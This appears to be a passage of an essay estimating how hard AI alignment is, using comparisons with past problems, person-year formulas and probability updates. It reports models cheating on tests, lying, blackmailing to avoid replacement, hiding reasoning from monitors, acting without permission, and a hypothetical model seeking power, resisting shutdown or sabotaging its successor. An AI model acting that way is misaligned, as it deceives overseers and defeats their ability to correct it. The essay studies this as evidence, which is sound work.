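| Nuclear reactors | Nature set the margin, people the design | Yes, so far | Partly | No | Yes | 4 years from the discovery of fission to a working reactor; accidents continued |
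| Airliners | Mostly people | Yes | Mostly | Rarely | Partly | 50 years for a nearly fortyfold fall in risk |
| Ciphers | People | Usually | Yes, through public attack | Yes | Partly | About 4 years for AES |
| Everyday software | People | Yes, so far | Poorly | Yes | Partly | Unfinished |
| Cancer | Nature | Yes, as a society | Partly | No, but tumours adapt | No | Unfinished |
| Smallpox | Nature | Yes, as a society | Yes | No | No | 184 years from the first vaccine |
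| P versus NP | Logic | Yes | Yes, a proof is a proof | No | Theory is the whole task | Unsolved after 55 years |
| Halting problem, perpetual motion | Logic and physics | Yes | Not applicable | No | No, people tried perpetual motion first | Never |
| AI safety, for models people can check | Mostly people | Yes, so far | Partly | Some users, and perhaps the model* | No | Unfinished |
| AI safety, for models beyond their overseers | People, rivals and human limits* | Perhaps not* | Perhaps not* | Perhaps the model* | Not so far | Unknown, perhaps with a deadline* |

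AI safety needs two rows because the answers differ so much. Everyday software is the fairest comparison for AI models that people can still check. Airliners are a reasonable guide to what companies could achieve with good investigation and shared reports, though airlines had decades to do it. Boilers are the best match for the problem of owners who know of a remedy but don't adopt it. The seL4 kernel is a better precedent than any of these for the software that confines a model.

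Apollo is a fair comparison for any part of AI safety work that managers can divide into known tasks, such as building secure data centres or running a very large set of tests. Learning how a model forms its goals is more like cancer research than Apollo.

No single solved problem has all the features that might make AI safety hard once models are more capable than their overseers. The Mars landers had to work without a rehearsal under real conditions, but nothing on Mars was trying to defeat them, and NASA could build another if one failed. People who defend everyday software face clever opponents, but they can try again after a failure. None of the solved problems required people to beat a capable opponent on the first attempt without a theory to guide them.

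That combination isn't certain, because the entries marked with asterisks are disputed. Most of them depend on whether methods that work on weaker models carry over to stronger ones. If they do, developers can rehearse properly and catch a model that works against them before it can do much harm. Airliners would then be a much fairer comparison than Mars.

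## From comparisons to an estimate of difficulty

No past problem shares every feature of AI safety, so estimating its difficulty requires combining several imperfect comparisons. One approach is to measure how much work each past problem took and ask how far AI safety has come after a similar amount of work.

### Counting person-years

The author who guessed in 2026 that alignment was 10–20% done tried this with Olah's marks. The figures are rough because the author asked language models to research each history and add up the people involved.

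| Problem | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Boiler safety, about 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Apollo and the rocketry that led to it, 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP, since 1971 | 3,000–6,000 so far |
| AI safety, since 2001 | 3,600–27,000 so far |

The rows don't all count the same thing. The boiler figure includes only people whose main job was safety, and about two-thirds of their work was inspection. The Apollo figure includes everyone on the program, because it is hard to separate keeping a rocket safe from getting it to the Moon. The AI figure covers mostly research, with little that resembles routine inspection.

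The AI figure is also very uncertain. One of ChatGPT's estimates was 12,000 to 26,000 person-years, and one of Claude's was 5,300 to 8,700. The author found no clear reason for the difference and wondered whether one of the models was deliberately giving a bad answer. The table gives a range from the lowest estimate to the highest, with a middle value of about 10,000.

These counts of work help estimate the difficulty of AI safety only if more work can solve it. P versus NP, which is still unsolved, has taken less work than boiler safety, but few people would call it easier.

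If it is, we can compare the fields after equal amounts of work. Boiler safety had taken about 10,000 person-years by the 1880s. Engineers then had good safety valves, regular inspections and much of the theory of heat, and most of what remained was detailed work. Rocketry had taken about as much by 1950, when von Braun's team had test-fired captured German V-2 rockets in New Mexico and a Moon landing was still far off. The author thinks AI safety is less advanced than boiler safety was after that much work but more advanced than rocketry was, so it should need more work than boiler safety and less than Apollo.

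This conclusion depends mostly on a judgement of how advanced AI safety is. The author puts it ahead of early rocketry partly because investors are betting heavily that companies can build and control human-level AI. Their enthusiasm is better evidence that someone will build it than that anyone can control it. The boiler count also stops in 1900, when the author considers boilers reasonably safe, although explosions still killed 383 Americans in 1905. A later cut-off would raise the figure for boilers and bring it closer to the figure for AI safety.

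If 10,000 person-years are 10–20% of the work, the total is 50,000 to 100,000 person-years. Using the full range of the count widens this to between 18,000 and 270,000. Even the top of that range is less than a tenth of the work that went into Apollo.

### How long the rest would take

Suppose the total is 70,000 person-years, of which 60,000 remain. If L people work on the problem now and their number grows at a steady rate g, they will do L × (e^(gT) − 1) / g person-years of work in the next T years. Setting this equal to the remaining work, R, and solving for T gives

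T = ln(1 + gR / L) / g

| People working now | Years left if g = 0.25 (28% growth a year) | Years left if g = 0.5 (65% growth a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| 1,500 | 9.6 | 6.1 |
| 2,500 | 7.8 | 5.1 |

The top row uses Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which counted about 1,100 people working full-time in the field, roughly 600 of them in technical research. If the field has since grown about 25% a year, it had around 1,500 people by late 2026.

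But McAleese's count is stricter than the count behind the estimate of 10,000 person-years already done. A field of L people that has always grown at rate g has done L / g person-years, so 1,100 people growing at 0.25 would have done only 4,400. To have done 10,000, the field would need about 2,500 people, the figure used in the bottom row.

Using L / g for the work already done also makes the formula much simpler. If f is the fraction of the work that people have finished, then

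T = ln(1 / f) / g

The person-years cancel out, so estimating how many inspectors Victorian Britain employed affects the date only by helping someone guess f, the fraction of the work already done. The author calls that guess a gut feeling. With g at 0.25, the remaining work would take 6.4 years if f is 20%, 9.2 years if it is 10%, and 18.4 years if it is 1%.

Being wrong about f by a factor of ten adds only nine years, because the formula assumes that the field keeps growing. After 18 years at this rate, the field would have about 250,000 people, and somebody would have to find, train and pay them. The author would like alignment to be finished in about five years, but at 20% growth a year, the work would be only 25–50% done by then.

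### Allowing for overruns

People who plan large projects usually expect them to go better than they do. *How Big Things Get Done* (Flyvbjerg and Gardner, 2023) reports that only 8.5% of the more than 16,000 projects in Flyvbjerg's records met both their budget and their schedule. The average cost overrun was 73% for IT projects and 120% for nuclear power stations, but only 1% for solar farms, whose builders get practice by installing many identical panels.

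Flyvbjerg's remedy is to take the outside view and correct a plan's total by how far similar projects overran. British transport planners have had figures for this since 2004. A railway planner had to add 40% to the estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance.

We can apply the same correction to alignment. Adding 73% to the remaining 60,000 person-years gives about 104,000, and with 1,500 people and g at 0.25, the time left rises from 9.6 years to 11.6. Apollo cost nearly four times what Low's group had estimated, and an overrun that size would raise the time left to 14.5 years. Some overruns are also far larger than the average. Nearly one IT project in five went badly wrong, and these overran by 447% on average.

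Flyvbjerg's projects all had a plan and someone who roughly knew what to build. Nobody has a comparable plan for alignment, so 73% isn't a reliable upper limit.

### When nobody knows the order of magnitude

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests spreading our belief evenly across orders of magnitude when we don't know even roughly how much work a problem needs. The solution is then as likely to come between 10,000 and 20,000 person-years of work as between 20,000 and 40,000.

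Suppose we think there is an 80% chance that alignment needs between 10,000 person-years of work, which the field has already done, and 10 million. The other 20% covers the possibility that it needs more or that no amount of work will be enough. If we spread the 80% evenly over the three factors of ten in this range, each has a probability of about 27%, and each doubling of the total work has a probability of 8%. One extra person-year now has about one chance in 86,000 of finishing the job. Once the field has done 100,000 person-years, that chance will be roughly a tenth as large. This is Cotton-Barratt's argument for working on neglected problems, where a little work adds a larger proportion to the total.

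Spreading belief evenly gives a much less hopeful forecast than the gut feeling does. Someone who is sure that the field is 10% done expects it to finish in about nine years, when it will have done ten times as much work as it has so far. Under the even spread, the chance of finishing by then is 27%.

The even spread is too pessimistic if people can see how far they have come. By 1966, Apollo's managers could list the parts they had built and the ones they hadn't, and ignoring that list would have been a mistake. Alignment researchers have no agreed list, but they have evidence about how models behave, which should shift some belief from one part of the range to another.

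### Updating across Olah's scale

To update on a piece of evidence, we ask, for each of Olah's marks, how likely we would be to see that evidence if the mark were correct. We multiply each mark's probability by that likelihood, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose someone starts with the probabilities in the first row below, and then models behave well for several years in situations that people can check. The table shows two opinions about how surprising this good behavior would be if alignment were hard. All the numbers are invented.

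| | Trivial | Steam engine | Apollo | P versus NP | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 10% | 30% | 40% | 15% | 5% |
| Likelihood, if good behaviour is unsurprising | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| New probability | 12% | 36% | 38% | 11% | 4% |
| Likelihood, if good behaviour is surprising | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| New probability | 20% | 60% | 16% | 3% | 1% |

This person initially thinks there is a 60% chance that alignment is at least as hard as Apollo. The update lowers this to 52% under one opinion and 20% under the other. Both results are based on the same starting probabilities and evidence, and the opinions differ only about what a hard problem would look like at this stage.

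People also disagree about what the marks on such a scale predict. One reader of *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* would reverse part of its order. He thinks Constitutional AI works only in the easiest cases, because it puts more pressure on models to deceive people than human feedback does. Another reader compared the scale to ranking diseases, before anyone understands them, by how hard they are to cure. Doctors in 1971 could have ranked cancers this way, but the ranking would probably have been poor.

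### Why good behaviour may be weak evidence

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger in effect defends the first set of likelihoods. He thinks most current models are pretty well aligned. If developers only had to train away faults they can easily detect, he would put alignment at the trivial or steam engine mark. He still thinks it could well be as hard as Apollo, because the evidence so far does little to rule that out.

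When a person can read what a model did and see that it was wrong, developers can change the training and check whether the fault is gone. This should work whether alignment is as easy as building the steam engine or as hard as the Apollo program. The difference in difficulty appears only when models do work that people can't judge, and Hubinger says that current models haven't reached that point. People need help reading some of the models' longer work, but none of it is fundamentally beyond human judgment.

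In early 2024 he had set out three ways a model might acquire bad goals and estimated the chance that each would be catastrophic.

| How a model might become misaligned | Estimate in early 2024 | Position in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text is enough by itself | 5–10% | Looks less likely, now 1–5% |
| Later training brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Has happened, but in forms that are easy to spot |
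| Training on long tasks in the real world rewards seeking power | 20–25% | Developers have barely started such training |

If we take the middle of each range and treat the three as independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe was about 37% in 2024. The good news about the first threat, the one that worried him least, lowers that estimate to 3% and the total to 34%.

The second threat comes from the many characters a model learns to imitate from human writing. So far the misaligned ones have been bad at hiding. They write down their bad intentions while reasoning, and developers can provoke them with made-up scenarios. Hubinger expects more capable models to hide better, and notes that models are already getting better at recognising tests. One reply is that human writing contains no examples of a real misaligned superintelligence, so bad characters should keep misbehaving in recognisably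 human ways. This is reassuring about models that have had only a little further training, but less so about heavily trained ones, because training rewards whatever works and tends to remove characters that give themselves away.

He finds the third threat most concerning. Suppose a company trains a model to run a business and rewards it for the money it makes over a year. Gathering resources and influence and avoiding being switched off will all help it make money. A model that came to pursue these things for itself would have a reason to behave well during training, to avoid being changed. Its developers would then see good behaviour whether or not the training had worked.

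If Hubinger is right, another year of good behaviour on checkable work should barely change anyone's estimate. Some experiments would change it more. For example, researchers can train a model to have a hidden fault and then ask a second team to find it. If alignment were very hard, it would be much more surprising for the second team's tools to reliably find faults that the model's behaviour doesn't reveal than for a model to behave well on checkable work. Success would therefore be much stronger evidence that alignment isn't very hard.

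### The case for optimism

Jan Leike, who also works on alignment at Anthropic, made a more hopeful case in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026. A year earlier he had been nervous enough to write an internal memo. Companies had begun to train models much more heavily by trial and error, and the results were worrying. Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat on tests of its code, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most of these models would readily blackmail people to avoid being replaced.

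He says that memo "didn't age well". Over six months in 2025, each new Claude model did better than the last on Anthropic's main test of alignment, in which one AI tries to provoke the model into misbehaving and another judges the result. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved. Simple remedies often worked. For example, after Anthropic added some training material aimed at blackmail and similar behaviour, the rate of such behaviour fell to essentially zero and stayed there.

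Leike also responds to the suspicion that models scored well only because they recognised the tests. Anthropic found training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much better at telling when it was being tested. Removing that data made the model worse at recognising tests and also less misaligned. If good scores had depended on recognising tests, they should have got worse. This is better evidence than the scores alone, though it comes from one model and from the company that sells it.

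He agrees with Hubinger that the hard part is still unsolved, and says researchers are working "on easy mode" while they can read and understand what models produce. He is more hopeful about how to get past that stage. He thinks people need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. They could check the model's work because it would be working in their own field at about their own level. Leike had described much the same plan in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), when he worked at OpenAI. By 2026 he thought such a model was in sight, and Claude was already writing almost all of his colleagues' research code.

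Under the time formula, if AI made 1,500 people as productive as 15,000, the time left would fall from 9.6 years to 2.8. The actual gain was much smaller when Leike wrote. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools, so the tools were equivalent to having 11–33% more staff. A 33% increase would save about one year.

A person-year of AI work also counts only if the work is sound. Leike admits that his team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks with no clear right answer, and alignment research is full of them. But he argues that researchers can already measure progress in several areas and can have models repeat important results many times. A reader of the essay objected that repetition helps much less when the same model does all the work. Five independent reviewers who each miss a flaw 30% of the time will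 all miss it about once in 400 cases, but five copies of one model may all miss it 30% of the time. The reader added that research involves small judgements throughout, from how to lay out code to which results look interesting, so people can't single out the risky parts to check.

Hubinger supports automating alignment research too, but he thinks people may face some of the hard problems before the automated researchers are ready. He also worries about sabotage. If developers used a misaligned model to design its successor, the model wouldn't need to be able to take over the world itself. It could pass its goals on to the more capable successor and leave the takeover to that model.

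That is a reply to another common reason for optimism, which is that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough, argues that they can do this because no single new model will be able to overpower everyone. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes him alongside several people who have become less worried. David Dalrymple, who runs a research programme for the British government's ARIA agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

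Going from 45% to 6.5% means dividing the odds by about twelve, so Dalrymple's evidence must be about twelve times as likely in a world that survives as in one that doesn't. That ratio is even higher than the second set of likelihoods in the table allows. If Hubinger is right, good behaviour alone can't justify the change. But Dalrymple is also relying on methods that use weaker, trusted models to supervise stronger ones. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agrees that simple versions have worked better than he expected, though he thinks a lot will break down once models are far more capable than people.

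### What happened in 2026

The evidence from the rest of 2026 was mixed. In March, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* said more capable models were also better aligned on several measures, but their alignment wasn't improving fast enough to match the higher stakes. In April, Anthropic published *Automated Alignment Researchers*, on using language models to study how people can supervise stronger ones. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

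Then in September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest with users than its immediate predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely than that predecessor to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

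This counts against the idea that alignment improves automatically as models become more capable. Tests also caught the fault before it reached the public. Suppose the likelihood of such an episode is 0.3 if alignment is trivial, 0.7 if it is like the steam engine, and 1 if it is any harder. Someone who had accepted Hubinger's argument, and so held probabilities of 12%, 36%, 38%, 11% and 4%, would move to about 4%, 31%, 47%, 13% and 4%. After several years of good and bad news, the main change from that person's starting estimate is that "trivial" has lost more than half its probability, mostly to Apollo.

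By mid-November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi's *AI #195* listed among that week's new models. The gap of about seven weeks suggests that the company quickly found a remedy, or at least produced a model that did well enough on its tests, but it doesn't show whether the cause is gone.

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, is less impressed by quick remedies than Leike was in January. In his November lectures, published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argued that training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks no proposed fix is reliable yet. Leike's blackmail rate of zero is compatible with the cheating Christiano describes, because a company can remove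 one behaviour completely while a more general tendency survives.

The most worrying report is also the hardest to check. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, they said that some models had hidden how they reached their answers, or had given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. If they are right, developers have begun to see the kind of misalignment that Hubinger said they hadn't yet seen, and the estimate should move towards the hard end by more than it did for GPT-6.1 Astra. But the sources are unnamed, and the models didn't hide things well enough to avoid being caught. An Anthropic spokesperson pointed out that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a good reason not to assume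 that every cancelled release avoided a danger.

Hubinger is no less worried than before. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%, according to Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*. He said the risk from present models was low, but Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

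Estimates of the chance of doom depend on how people will behave as well as on how hard alignment is. Alex Turner, who resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026, thinks technical alignment research is going better than expected, but he still puts the chance of doom at 25%, according to Shapira in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*. Greenblatt thinks the risk from misalignment could be as low as 7% if governments cooperated and companies invested heavily in safety. Someone can therefore think that alignment is fairly easy and that the danger is high, because even an easy problem is deadly if nobody does the work to solve it.

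### Picking a reference class to suit the conclusion

All of these methods require someone to choose which past cases to compare with AI. A sceptic might say this makes them worthless, since an optimist can pick airliners and a pessimist can pick cancer, and both can claim to follow the evidence.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The couple renovating their kitchen faced a mild form of it, since they could compare themselves with all ten neighbours or only with the two who had moved a wall.

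Alan Hájek (2007), in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too*, argues that defining probability differently doesn't avoid the reference class problem. The problem obviously affects the view that a probability is a frequency, but he finds versions of it in the other main theories too. His answer is to treat every probability as conditional on something. On that view, alignment has a chance of being solved only given some description of it, such as a large engineering project or a hard conjecture, and people who quote a number should say which description they are using.

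Daniel Kokotajlo made a related complaint in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). Research on forecasting supports starting from the base rate in a well-chosen reference class, but he noticed that people had begun to use "outside view" for much else, including loose analogies, deference to experts and suspicion of anything that sounds strange. These may be good or bad ways of thinking, but the research on base rates isn't evidence for them. He suggested that people drop the phrase and say which method they are using. By that standard, "AI safety is like boiler safety" is usually an analogy, and it becomes a forecast from a reference class only when somebody lists the other members of the class, including the failures.

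A forecaster can reduce the problem by using several classes and stating the weight given to each. Suppose we want to estimate the chance that fifteen years of serious effort would solve alignment.

| Reference class | Success within about 15 years | Optimist's weight | Pessimist's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large national programmes with the basic science in hand | 80% (a guess) | 60% | 20% |
| Campaigns to eradicate a human disease | 14% (one in seven) | 20% | 40% |
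| Famous mathematical conjectures, before AI began proving them | 9% | 20% | 40% |
| Weighted average | | 53% | 25% |

If each had picked a single favourite class, the optimist would have said 80% and the pessimist 9%. Weighting the classes brings them to 53% and 25%, still a large disagreement but a much smaller one. The 80% is a guess because nobody seems to keep a complete list of such programmes that includes the failures, and because governments screened many of them for feasibility first, which raises their success rate.

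A stated weight is much easier to argue with than an analogy, even though people will probably choose weights to suit their conclusions. All three classes may also be bad matches for AI safety. In this table, moving ten percentage points of weight from the two lower classes to national programmes raises the estimate by about seven points, while replacing the conjectures' 9% with 20% raises it by at most about four. So optimists and pessimists should spend most of their time arguing about whether researchers already have the basic science that a national programme would need.
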